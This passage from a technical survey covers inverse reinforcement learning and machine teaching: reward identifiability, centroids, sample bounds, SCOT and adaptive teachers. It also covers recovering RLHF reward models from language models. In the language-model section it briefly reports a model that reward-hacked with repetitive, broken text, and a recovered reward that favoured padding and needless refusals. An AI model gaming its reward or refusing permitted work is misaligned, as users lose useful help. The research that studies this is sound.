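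The difference matters most when a decisive action is rare. Compare the true weights (−1, −4) with another rival, (−2, −4), under which the agent should again cross the grey cell. Let the learner see the optimal trip from the top right and apply β = 1:

- The move down from the top right favours the true weights by 2.15 to 1.
- The remaining three moves favour the rival by 1.34, 1.23 and 1.46 to 1, which multiply to 2.41.

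The trip as a whole slightly favours the rival, by 1.12 to 1, although no optimal agent with the rival's weights would ever take it. The three later moves would be optimal under either set of weights, but the rival penalises white cells and wasted moves more heavily, so it better explains why the demonstrator never bumps into a wall. Every further trip from the other cells increases the ratio in the rival's favour.

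If the demonstrator chose at random with β = 1, it would bump into walls fairly often, and with enough data the likelihood would favour the true reward. The learner goes wrong because it applies that model to a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. A learner that can use larger weights could also avoid the error by choosing (−2, −8), which explains all four moves better than either candidate, but a prior or a limit on the weights' size may prevent this.

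Feature matching and maximum entropy also weigh evidence by frequency, because feature counts are averages over trips. Ng and Russell's program counts each state once, however often the agent visits it. Counting each constraint once preserves the influence of rare evidence, but it also means no amount of later data can outweigh a single mistaken action.

### Choosing from the middle of the set

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes using the average, or centroid, of the feasible reward set as the reward to act on in a new environment. As with the Bayesian mean, planning with the centroid gives the policy with the lowest average loss over the set.

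The set of rewards is unbounded, so it has no average unless we limit it. The usual approach is to keep only rewards between −1 and 1 and treat them as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this apparently neutral choice can favour some policies over others. This happens even in the grid, which has only two weights. If both weights are uniform between −1 and 1, then before any demonstration the policy that crosses grey from the top right is about 1.5 times as likely to be optimal as the one that goes around.

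Their remedy is to limit the values and the gaps between actions instead of the rewards themselves, which gives every deterministic policy an equal share. The centroid then has a simple formula for each behavioural model. Up to scale and an added constant, the reward for taking action a in state s is:

- for an optimal demonstrator, 1 if a is the demonstrated action and 0 if it is not, in every state the demonstrator visits;
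- for maximum causal entropy, log π(a | s);
- for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, log π(a | s) minus the log probability of the most likely action in that state.

These formulas require no planning or knowledge of the transition probabilities. But they also show how little demonstrations alone reveal about an agent's reward, since the average of the rewards that could explain its behavior favors the actions it took. In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the arrow actions and found that the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions, which is close to imitation learning.

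The learner needs features that connect one state to another if it is to do more than replay the demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-legged robot whose footstep planner used a cost function recovered from an expert's demonstrations. Learning that function allowed the planning strategy to transfer to different terrain.

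The robustness paper takes a more cautious approach. For each policy the learner might deploy, it finds the largest loss that any feasible reward could produce, and it picks the policy for which this worst case is smallest:

minimise over π the max over feasible R of Loss(R, π).

Suppose a learner on the grid has seen only the weaker demonstration from the bottom middle, which shows that grey is no better than white. Assume that white has a penalty of 1 and grey has a penalty between 1 and 5. From the top right, going around loses at most 1.39 and crossing loses at most 2.21, so a learner that must choose one route goes around to limit its maximum loss. If grey's penalty could be at most 3, crossing would lose at most 0.41, and the learner would cross. The learner's choice therefore depends as much on the assumed range as on the demonstration.

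The smallest worst-case loss also measures how inadequate the data are for the task. If it is too large, the learner needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli also show that, when the task is to output a reward, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible reward set, which means it could not have produced the demonstrations.

### How many demonstrations are enough

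For a deterministic, optimal demonstrator, the centroid requires just one visit to each state that the demonstrator ever reaches. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the learner recovers it exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

N ≥ log(number of states reached / δ) / p

trajectories, where p is the chance that a trajectory passes through the least-visited of those states. If trips on the six-cell grid start equally often in each of the five cells, p is 0.2, and about 24 trips are enough for 95% confidence. A teacher could choose the starts and show every action in two trips, one from the top right and one from the grey cell.

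For the other two models, the learner has to estimate probabilities, so it needs repeated visits. The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, and grows further if the demonstrator takes some actions rarely.

The form of IRL that underlies maximum causal entropy looks for the reward under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best entropy-seeking policy. Earlier guarantees bounded its excess loss at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a rate of 1/n, so cutting the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n.

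The proof assumes independent trajectories of fixed length, a reward that is linear in bounded features, and a learner that can plan in the environment. The demonstrator need not fit the model; if it doesn't, the learner converges to the best approximation available. The data also need not include every state, because the error measure gives less weight to reward differences that hardly affect behaviour, and none to those that don't affect it. A fast rate therefore applies only to what the demonstrations can reveal about the reward, and the rest stays unknown however large n gets.

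Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also compare this objective with maximising the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. The two match given unlimited data, or on any data set if the environment has no randomness. Otherwise they differ, and the likelihood can have several separate peaks, which makes the best reward harder to find.

### Recovering the reward of a language model

Researchers can test IRL on language models in a way they can't on people or animals, because they can know the true reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model scores a language model's replies, and training pushes the language model toward high scores. Researchers can then use IRL to try to reconstruct those scores from the replies alone. Studies so far have mostly compared replies from before and after this training, using models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are small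 by current standards.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then fitted a linear reward by a maximum-margin method, doubling the penalty for scoring a toxic text above a non-toxic one. The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it sounds, because the training pairs set non-toxic text against toxic text, so a learner could score well by only learning to detect toxicity. The recovered rewards also slightly outperformed the original reward model on this measure, which a faithful copy would not do.

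A better check is to train a fresh model on the recovered reward. For the smaller model, this reduced the chance of a toxic continuation from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, training on the original reward lowered it only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so there was little change to reproduce. Joselowitz and colleagues also kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting and found several that classified about equally well but assigned quite different scores.

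Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, addressed this ambiguity with Bayesian IRL. They treated each reply as a single action with nothing after it, which removes the costly planning step, and assumed that the trained model prefers its own reply y to the original model's reply y′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−αw · (φ(y) − φ(y′)))).

The constant α has the same role as β. Bou and colleagues processed the data in five batches, using each posterior as the prior for the next, and the posterior narrowed each time. A posterior based on a wrong model also narrows as data accumulate, so narrowing alone proves little. They also trained models on the recovered rewards. The model trained on the first batch's reward produced repetitive, broken-off text that avoided toxic words without saying anything useful. This is reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the reward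 was for. Rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. On helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity, the recovered reward identified the trained model's reply in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The closest recovery so far comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They start from the fact that RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If k is the strength of that penalty, the ideal trained model gives reply y to prompt x with probability

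P_trained(y | x) ∝ P_original(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/k).

Taking logarithms gives

R(x, y) = k log(P_trained(y | x) / P_original(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every reply to that prompt. In this setting the behaviour determines the reward almost completely, which is far more than an optimal agent's actions on the grid do. Beigi and colleagues estimate it by showing a learner one reply from the trained model among four from the original, and adjusting its scores until the trained model's reply comes out on top.

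They tested this on five known reward models. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards, where 1 means an identical ordering, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Given a pair of replies, the recovered and true rewards gave the same reply the higher score in 84% to 88% of cases. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the originals, with GPT-4 as the judge and 50% meaning no difference.

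Beigi and colleagues also tried two methods that don't recover a reward. Training a model to imitate the replies gave a win rate of 38.5%, compared with 48.1% for IRL. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the trained model's replies over the original's, reached 49.6%. Recovering the reward therefore reproduced the behaviour no better than the best direct method, but it let the researchers inspect the reward itself. They broke it down into features and found some that favoured padding and needless refusals.

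## How machine teaching selects demonstrations

In the teaching problem for IRL, the teacher looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that keeps the learner's policy loss within ε. In principle, the teacher could run IRL on every set and keep the smallest one that qualifies. The six-cell grid has five starting cells, so there are 32 sets to try. A nine-by-nine grid with one state-action pair per cell has 2⁸¹ sets, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Practical methods therefore replace policy loss with a quantity the teacher can calculate without running the learner.

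### Measuring uncertainty by volume

Cakmak and Lopes used the volume of the feasible reward set. They estimated it by drawing N random weight vectors from a box, in which every weight lies between a lower and an upper limit, and counting how many of them fit the demonstrations:

G(D) = (number of sampled vectors that satisfy every inequality from D) / N.

Brown and Niekum later named the method uncertainty volume minimisation (UVM). It has five steps.

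1. Compute the optimal policy for the true weights.
2. Follow this policy from each possible starting state to get the candidate demonstrations.
3. For each candidate, calculate what G would be after adding it to the demonstrations chosen so far.
4. Add the candidate that gives the lowest G.
5. Stop when G falls below a threshold, and otherwise return to step 3.

If the policy chooses randomly among several equally good actions, the algorithm first picks the starting state that reduces G most on average. It then samples several trajectories from that state and keeps the best one.

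On the six-cell grid the volumes are simple enough to calculate exactly. With both weights between −1 and 1, a first demonstration leaves the following share of the box:

| Start of the trip | Share of rewards still feasible |
|---|---|
| Top right | 4.9% |
| Bottom right | 12.5% |
| Bottom middle | 12.5% |
| Grey cell | 23.8% |
| Bottom left | 50% |

The algorithm picks the trip from the top right, where the agent makes its detour. Adding any other trip would not reduce the volume further, so the teaching set contains only this one.

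Cakmak and Lopes ran the algorithm on two maps, with two reward functions for each. The first map has one target and two kinds of terrain, and the algorithm selected a single demonstration for each reward function. When both terrains carry the same penalty, the demonstration starts at the farthest point from which the two routes to the target are equally long. When dark squares carry a larger penalty, it starts where the longer route over light squares is only slightly better than the shorter one over dark squares. The second map has two targets, and one demonstration is not enough because an agent might head for one target just to avoid the other.

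Chosen starting points had a 16-fold advantage over random ones on the first map and an 8-fold advantage on the second, when the learner was judged by how often its actions matched the true policy. Ratios like these depend heavily on how rare the informative starts are. On the six-cell grid, only one start in five shows the detour, so a learner that sees random trips needs an average of five to see it.

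### Where the volume misleads

A small volume does not guarantee a small policy loss, and the right threshold differs from task to task. On the first map, the best demonstration left 16% of the volume when the terrains carried the same penalty, but only 0.06% when dark squares carried a larger one. If the threshold is too high, the algorithm stops before the learner knows enough, and if it is too low, the algorithm never stops. On the six-cell grid, for example, even the complete policy leaves 4.9% of the box, so a threshold of 1% cannot be met.

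Brown and Niekum avoided the threshold in their tests by stopping when no further demonstration lowered G. They also identified two flaws that this stopping rule does not fix.

Estimating the volume by sampling fails when there are many features. Suppose the demonstrations settle only whether each weight is positive or negative. With k features, this leaves a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the box of possible weight vectors, or about one part in a million for 20 features. A sample of 10,000 vectors would probably contain none from that region. The algorithm would then estimate the uncertainty as zero and stop, although the learner would still know nothing about how the features trade off against each other. Calculating the volume exactly is intractable in high dimensions.

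The other flaw appears when two actions are equally good. Suppose the white and grey cells in the six-cell grid both have a penalty of 1, and the top right cell is red with a penalty of 2. From the bottom middle, the agent can go left and then up, or up and then left, for the same total penalty. If the teacher shows both routes, the learner infers from one that w1 ≤ w0 and from the other that w0 ≤ w1, so the two weights must be equal. In the three-dimensional space of weights, the points where w0 = w1 form a plane, which has no volume, so G drops to zero and the algorithm stops.

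The two routes don't determine how large the penalty for red is. A learner could believe that the penalty is only 0.2. Starting from the bottom right, it would then go home across the red cell, which earns 0.9 less reward under the true weights than going left.

The greedy rule even favours this mistake, because showing the second of two tied actions removes all the remaining volume, and no other demonstration can remove more. Taking more samples does not help, since the volume really is zero. A teacher could avoid the problem by always showing the same one of the tied actions, but the difficulty with many features would remain.

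### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum proposed Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) as an alternative that does not measure volume. A teacher who knows the policy can list the half-spaces that define its behavioural equivalence class, then look for the fewest demonstrations that together convey them all. This is an instance of the set cover problem, the problem of finding the fewest sets, from a given collection, that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are half-spaces, and each demonstration is treated as the set of half-spaces it conveys.

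The first step is to solve for the optimal policy under the true weights. On the six-cell grid, this policy detours around the grey cell.

The next step is to compute the feature counts of that policy from every state. Each state's count is its own features plus γ times the expected count of the next state, so the teacher only has to solve a set of linear equations. For the grid, counting back from the terminal cell gives:

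| Starting cell | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (trip ends) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 1.9 | 0 |
| Bottom middle | 2.71 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3.439 | 0 |
| Top right | 4.0951 | 0 |

The teacher then lists the half-spaces. At the top right, for example, the feature counts for going down and going left differ by (2.2851, −0.9), which gives w1 ≤ 2.539w0. SCOT scales each difference to length 1, here (0.930, −0.366), so that it can recognise when two different choices lead to the same half-space. The grid's 15 inequalities reduce to four half-spaces:

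| Half-space | Demonstrated moves that give it | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| w0 ≤ 0 | The move from any cell | Yes |
| w1 ≤ 2.539w0 | Down from the top right | Yes |
| w1 ≤ w0 | Left from the bottom middle | No |
| w1 ≤ 0.1w0 | Left from the grey cell | No |

Linear programming provides the last column. To test w1 ≤ w0, the teacher removes it from the list and finds the largest value of w1 − w0 that the other inequalities allow. They imply that w1 − w0 ≤ 1.539w0, which cannot be positive because w0 ≤ 0, so w1 ≤ w0 is redundant and the teacher drops it. The teacher keeps w1 ≤ 2.539w0 because the weights (−1, −1) satisfy every other inequality on the list but give w1 − 2.539w0 = 1.539, which violates this one.

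The last step is to generate a trip from every start and repeatedly add the one that covers the most half-spaces not yet covered. Each of the other trips covers only w0 ≤ 0, while the trip from the top right covers both remaining half-spaces, so SCOT picks it and stops. The volume method gives the same result, but with SCOT the teacher needs no samples or threshold.

Without the linear programming, the teacher would also have had to cover the half-space w1 ≤ 0.1w0. Only a trip from the grey cell produces that half-space, so the teaching set would have doubled in size without giving the learner any new information.

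With two features, at most two half-spaces can remain after this step, because a wedge in a plane has only two edges. Bharti, Wright and colleagues point out in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) that there is no such limit with three or more features. Their learner copies actions instead of inferring a reward, but it also gets a half-space from every rejected action, and they use the same kind of cover to teach it.

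In one of their examples, a player sees a board with six slots, each either empty or holding one of four kinds of diamond. The player must pick the diamond with the most edges or, if several tie, the rightmost of these. There are 15,624 possible boards, but a cover of two is enough to teach the rule if the learner scores each slot by a weighted sum of its position and its number of edges. On one board the best diamonds tie, and picking the rightmost shows that a slot scores higher the further right it is. The other board has the best diamond in slot 1 and a diamond with one edge fewer in slot 6, and picking slot 1 shows that one extra edge adds more to the score than being five slots further right.

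### SCOT and the volume method compared

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features and averaged the results. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, and the learner looked for the reward that made the demonstrations most likely. They also gave the learner random pairs from the optimal policy.

| Method | Pairs shown | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time to select (seconds) |
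|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVM, 10,000 samples | 3.9 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| UVM, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| UVM, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| UVM, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.67% | 1.0 |
| SCOT without dropping redundant half-spaces | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.62% | 12.4 |

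The best run of the volume method took almost three hours per grid, and the learner still chose the wrong action in about 15 of the 81 cells. SCOT selected demonstrations in about one second, and the learner made a mistake in roughly every second grid. Brown and Niekum attribute the small difference between the two versions of SCOT to randomness in the learner's search.

The random pairs are a fairer comparison for SCOT, because UVM stopped with at most half as many pairs. Compared with a random set of about the same size, SCOT reduced wrong actions from 10.1% to 0.67% and policy loss from 0.015 to 0.001. But even the random set had a much lower loss than UVM, so most of UVM's poor result comes from stopping too early.

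Both flaws of the volume method could have caused this. Increasing the number of samples from 1 million to 10 million barely reduced the number of wrong actions, which suggests that ties were at least part of the problem. To remove ties from the comparison, Brown and Niekum ran a second test on six-by-six grids, in which the teacher always showed the same action in each state. They varied the number of features and gave UVM a million samples. SCOT selected more demonstrations as the number of features grew, but the number UVM selected levelled off and even fell slightly. With ten or more features, UVM consistently selected too few.

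### How close SCOT comes to the minimum

The greedy rule does not always find the smallest cover. Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation (about 0.63) to the minimum number of demonstrations. This cannot be literally true, since no teaching set can be smaller than the smallest one. The factor applies to maximum coverage, a related problem in which the number of sets is fixed and the aim is to cover as many items as possible.

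Chekuri (2018), in *CS 583*, a set of lecture notes on approximation algorithms, derives the guarantees for both problems from one argument. Suppose the best k demonstrations cover all n half-spaces. At any point, these k demonstrations would also cover everything that is still missing, so at least one of them covers 1/k of it or more. The greedy choice does at least as well. After i choices, the number of half-spaces still missing is therefore at most

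(1 − 1/k)ⁱ n.

After k choices, at most n/e of the n half-spaces remain uncovered. The greedy rule has therefore covered at least 63% of the half-spaces, using as many demonstrations as would have been enough to cover them all. To cover every half-space, it may need up to k(ln n + 1) demonstrations.

Chekuri also gives an example in which the greedy rule does badly. Suppose there are 30 half-spaces, and two demonstrations cover 15 each, with no overlap. Four others, also without overlap, cover 16, 8, 4 and 2, each taking half from each group of 15. The greedy rule first picks the demonstration that covers 16. It then picks the one that covers 8, because either of the two large ones would add only 7 new half-spaces. The same thing happens at every later step, so the rule picks four demonstrations when two would be enough. After its first two choices it has covered 24 of the 30, which is well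 above 63%.

Feige proved in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) that no efficient algorithm for set cover can guarantee an approximation factor better than ln n by any fixed proportion, unless a whole class of hard problems has surprisingly fast algorithms. Bharti and colleagues proved that finding the smallest teaching set for their copying learner is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient exact method for it.

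The guarantee is much stronger when each demonstration is short. Young (2008), in *Greedy Set-Cover Algorithms*, proves that the greedy rule never uses more than

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d

times the minimum, where d is the largest number of items in any one set. A single state-action pair gives at most one half-space for each rejected action. With four actions, d is 3 and the factor is 1.83. A trip of four moves can give up to 12 half-spaces, which raises the factor to 3.10. (Bharti and colleagues give the factor for single pairs as the logarithm of the number of rejected actions. That omits a smaller term and cannot hold when there are only two actions, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.)

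For the nine-by-nine grids, this means that the smallest covers contain at least 17.16/1.83 ≈ 9.4 pairs on average, if the agent had the usual four moves. UVM's best run stopped at 8.45, so it must have left half-spaces uncovered on some of the grids. These are worst-case bounds, and the greedy rule may do better in practice. When Bharti and colleagues tried it on 12 problems for which they knew the smallest teaching set, it found a set of that size every time.

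A complete cover also matters only if the learner infers the same half-spaces from a demonstration as the teacher does. Brown and Niekum assume that three kinds of learner, including Bayesian IRL, do so when the demonstrations contain no errors. However, the teacher uses its own policy to predict what would follow a rejected action, while the learner uses the reward weights it is considering, so they can infer different half-spaces.

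On the six-cell grid, the teacher's calculation and the learner's inference disagree if the demonstrations are single state-action pairs. The teacher calculates that the move down from the top right covers both half-spaces on its own. But under the weights (1, −1), which reward white cells, the agent should stay on white cells forever, and moving down is as good a first step as bumping into the wall. The learner therefore cannot rule these weights out, although they lie far outside the behavioural equivalence class.

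The effect can be large. A Bayesian learner might start with all weights between −1 and 1 equally likely and assume an almost perfect demonstrator. After seeing this one move, it would assign about a 72% probability to white cells being rewarding, and if it planned with its average weights, it would never finish a trip. The full trip from the top right prevents this error, because its last move, into the terminal cell, would be a mistake if white cells were rewarding. A learner that picks the most likely reward, like the one in the nine-by-nine test, avoids the error even with the single move, because only weights inside the class make going down the single best action.

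Even when the half-spaces agree, a cover puts the learner's weights in the class, but they may lie on its boundary, where ties can still lead to a loss.

Cakmak and Lopes proved a bound for the volume method with the factor 1 − 1/e. The factor fits the problem here because they compare sets by how much volume they remove. However, their printed inequality mistakenly applies the factor to the negative of the remaining volume, which would mean that the greedy rule leaves less volume than the best possible set. In the correct version, the greedy rule removes at least 63% as much volume as the best set of the same size. This is a weak guarantee for teaching, because the greedy set might leave 37% of the box even if the best set removes nearly everything.

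### What the teacher has to know

SCOT solves the teaching problem only for ε = 0. It treats all half-spaces as equally important, however much loss the learner would incur from missing one. A teacher who can accept some loss may need to demonstrate less. On the six-cell grid with true weights (−1, −4), the trip from the bottom middle limits the policy loss to about 0.26, as long as the learner's weights create no ties. This trip has two moves instead of four, so a teacher who accepts a loss of 0.3 could demonstrate half as many state-action pairs.

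The method also needs the true reward, because it starts by computing the optimal policy. A learner therefore cannot use the method to choose its own questions, but researchers can use it afterwards to judge how good those questions were.

The teacher must also know how the environment works, because the feature counts depend on the transition probabilities. Brown and Niekum note that a teacher without a model can estimate these counts from experience, even if the states are continuous. With continuous states, the teacher cannot list every state and has to work with a sample. The cover is then complete only for the sampled states and may miss a half-space that arises from other states.

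The teacher and learner must also use the same features. If the learner cannot represent colour, the detour that SCOT selects on the grid is the worst possible demonstration, because the only reward consistent with it is the all-zero reward.

Finally, the demonstrator must not make mistakes. If it slips at the top right and crosses the grey cell, the learner infers that w1 ≥ 2.539w0, which rules out the true weights. In a large collection of trips, correct choices at the same cell could outweigh the slip, at least if the learner's behavioural model allows for errors. SCOT removes this protection because it adds a demonstration only if it provides new information.

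Most work on teaching rewards has also assumed that the learner will act in the environment where it was taught. Larian and colleagues remove this restriction by extending SCOT to several environments.

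## Teachers who adapt and learners who ask

SCOT chooses its whole teaching set before teaching begins. A driving instructor adapts, assigning more parking practice after watching a student fail to park. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of teacher. In each round, the teacher observes the learner's current policy and shows one demonstration, and the learner then adjusts its reward weights.

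### One demonstration per round

Their learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, but it updates on the latest trip ξ instead of an average over all recorded trips:

w ← w + η(μ(ξ) − μ(π, s₀)).

Here μ(ξ) is the feature count of the demonstrated trip, and μ(π, s₀) is the feature count of the learner's policy from the same starting state. A cap on the length of w keeps the weights bounded.

In the earlier example of the driver's fork, with η = 0.1, a learner who believes that every square has a reward of −1 takes the long, shaded road with a probability of 31%. One demonstration of the long road changes the learner's weights to −1.13 for unshaded squares and −0.81 for shaded ones, which raises the probability to 49%. A second demonstration raises it to 62%. The gains shrink because the learner's feature counts get closer to the demonstrated ones, so a teacher who is watching the learner can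 move on to a different fork.

Kamalaruban and colleagues give selection rules for two teachers. The omniscient teacher knows the learner's weights, its update rule and a set of target weights w*. It picks the trip that brings the new weights closest to the target, which means minimising

η²‖μ(ξ) − μ(π, s₀)‖² − 2η(w* − w) · (μ(ξ) − μ(π, s₀)).

The first term penalises overshooting, and the second favours trips that push the weights toward the target. The black-box teacher doesn't know how the learner updates and can only estimate the learner's policy by testing it. It picks the trip on which the learner's return under the true reward differs most from its own. At the fork this gap is 0.75 before the first demonstration and 0.41 after the second.

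If the omniscient teacher can always close at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to w*, the number of demonstrations needed grows only as log(1/ε). For example, if each round closes 10% of the remaining distance, cutting the distance to a tenth takes 22 rounds. *Assisted Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Mittal and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, gives a bound on the number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε² for a teacher who shows random trips.

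The comparison overstates the adaptive teacher's advantage. Both results are upper bounds, but one bounds the distance to the target weights and the other bounds the learner's excess prediction loss. The fast rate also assumes that some honest demonstration always moves the learner in nearly the right direction, with an error that shrinks as the square of the required precision. An environment with a limited number of trips cannot supply such demonstrations forever.

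The experiments used a simulated car on 40 short two-lane roads of eight types, with obstacles such as stones, other cars and pedestrians. The learner had already trained on four of the types. Both adaptive teachers moved its weights toward the target faster than a random teacher did. On roads with a carpool lane, which the driver was supposed to avoid, the black-box teacher reduced the loss even faster than the omniscient one, because it chooses demonstrations where the learner's loss is greatest.

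The same rule can also lead the teacher to repeat demonstrations that don't help. In a second test, the carpool lane was desirable unless police were present, and a learner with a linear reward could not represent this exception. The black-box teacher kept demonstrating that road although the learner made no progress on it, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random teaching.

### Ordering by difficulty

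Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, choose trips by how unlikely the learner is to take them. They define a trip's difficulty for an agent as

difficulty(ξ) = 1 / Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ),

which is one divided by the probability that the agent's policy would choose all of the trip's actions. The teacher shows the trip with the highest ratio of the learner's difficulty to the teacher's own. For a teacher who always takes the long road, the ratio at the fork is 3.2 at first, then 2.1 after one demonstration and 1.6 after two.

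This rule requires only the two policies, not the learner's update rule or the true reward. It works for a maximum-entropy learner because the logarithm of the ratio equals the useful push, (w* − w) · (μ(ξ) − μ(π, s₀)), up to a term that Yengera and colleagues treat as the same for every trip. They use this to prove that the number of demonstrations again grows as log(1/ε), given small steps, a deterministic environment and a rich enough supply of trips. But the term is constant only among trips from the same starting state, so the ratio is a heuristic when the teacher is choosing the starting state, which is often all it can choose.

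The ratio rule still did well on the car roads. With a learner whose reward was nonlinear, it beat the omniscient teacher and roughly matched the black-box one. It also beat random teaching and SCOT throughout. SCOT probably did badly because it treats a constraint as taught once the learner has seen it, but this learner takes only a small step after each demonstration and needs repetition.

The adaptive teachers produced sensible lesson plans without anyone programming an order. When the learner's performance slipped on a road type it had mastered, the ratio teacher went back to that type. In the 2018 experiments, one learner still had to learn about carpool lanes and pedestrians. The teacher started with carpool lanes, which fill half the cells on their roads, and later added pedestrians, which occupy only a tenth.

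### When the teacher sees little of the learner

Estimating a learner's policy can take more work than teaching it. After every five demonstrations, the black-box teacher tested its learner five times on each of the 40 roads, so it watched 200 trips to choose five demonstrations. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) allow the teacher one learner trip per round. Their teacher chooses where that trip starts, runs IRL on it to estimate the learner's current reward function, and uses the difficulty ratio to pick a demonstration.

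The learner changes after every lesson, so old trips reflect rewards it no longer holds. When choosing the next start, the teacher therefore gives each trip 0.4 times the weight of the one after it. The teacher estimates the learner's reward by starting from its previous estimate and fitting only the newest trip. The table gives the number of rounds until the learner's policy loss fell to each level, averaged over 16 runs on the car roads.

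| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| Sees one trip per round, from a random start | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Sees one trip per round, from a chosen start | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, but treats the learner as unchanging | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Knows the learner's exact policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

A teacher with full knowledge of the policy taught about 3.6 times as fast as random demonstrations at the strictest level, and a teacher with one trip per round taught about twice as fast. Choosing where that trip started helped mainly in the early rounds. A teacher who ignored the learner's progress did worse than one who didn't look at the learner at all.

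Despite the paper's title, the learner in this test copied actions instead of inferring a reward. The teacher still modelled it as a maximum-entropy IRL learner, so the method can tolerate at least this error about how the learner works.

### Learners who see fewer features

An adaptive teacher can correct for a slow learner, but more demonstrations may not help one who cannot see what the reward depends on. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, represent the learner's view by a matrix A, so that the learner sees Aφ(s) instead of φ(s). Two policies look the same to this learner if A turns the difference between their feature counts into zero. The teaching risk is the most true reward that an invisible difference of length 1 can carry:

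ρ = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1,

where the true weights w have length 1. If the learner matches the teacher's feature counts as far as it can see, the difference in true return is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature counts.

On the six-cell grid, the learner that cannot see colour observes only the total of white and grey cells, so it cannot detect when one is traded for the other. With true weights in the ratio −1 to −4, the teaching risk is 0.51. If both colours had the same penalty, the risk would be zero, because colour would not affect the reward.

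When the risk is high, an optimal demonstration can be the wrong one to show. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the agent must move left or right at every step. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher goes to the right end and moves back and forth between the last two cells. A learner that matches the teacher's visits to the middle cell might instead move back and forth between the two cells at the left end. If γ is 0.9 and all starting cells are equally likely, the teacher's policy has a return of 6.20 and the learner's has a return of −6.20.

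Suppose the teacher instead moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right. The return is then 2.09 if the learner picks the correct side and −2.09 if it doesn't. This demonstration suits a teacher who wants to limit the worst case. If the learner is equally likely to pick either side, both demonstrations give an average return of zero.

The better remedy is to add a feature, for example by installing a sensor on a robot or telling a person what to look out for. Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds whichever available feature lowers the teaching risk the most, lets the learner train, and repeats. In 100 random 20-by-20 grids, the algorithm worked much better than adding features at random. It did almost as well as a method that simulated the learner with every candidate feature, but that method is far slower and requires knowing the learner's algorithm.

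A high teaching risk doesn't always lead to a high loss. In their simulations, learners often performed well at fairly high risk, especially when γ was close to 1 and it was worthwhile for an agent to travel to any distant reward it could recognise.

Haug and colleagues also prove that if the risk is above zero, the optimal policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward the learner can represent. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary, but in a finite environment this set has corners. On the six-cell grid with true weights of (−1, −2), the colour-blind learner has a risk of 0.32, yet it can explain every optimal move as taking the shortest route.

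### Teaching a class

Learners can also differ in what their actions do. In *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, Lopes and Melo (2019) ask when one set of demonstrations can teach several such learners. In their main example, action b leads from state 1 to a permanent reward of 1 per step, while action a leads from state 1 through state 2 to a permanent reward of 2 per step. Action a always works for learner A, but for learner B it works with probability p and otherwise leaves the learner in state 1.

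With γ = 0.9, action a is worth 16.2 to learner A and action b is worth 9, so A should choose a. If p is 0.05, action a is worth only 5.6 to learner B, who should choose b. The teacher must therefore show different actions in state 1, although both learners should end up with the same reward. The switch comes at p = (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.11. (Lopes and Melo's formula gives 0.14 because it omits a discount factor from the value of b.)

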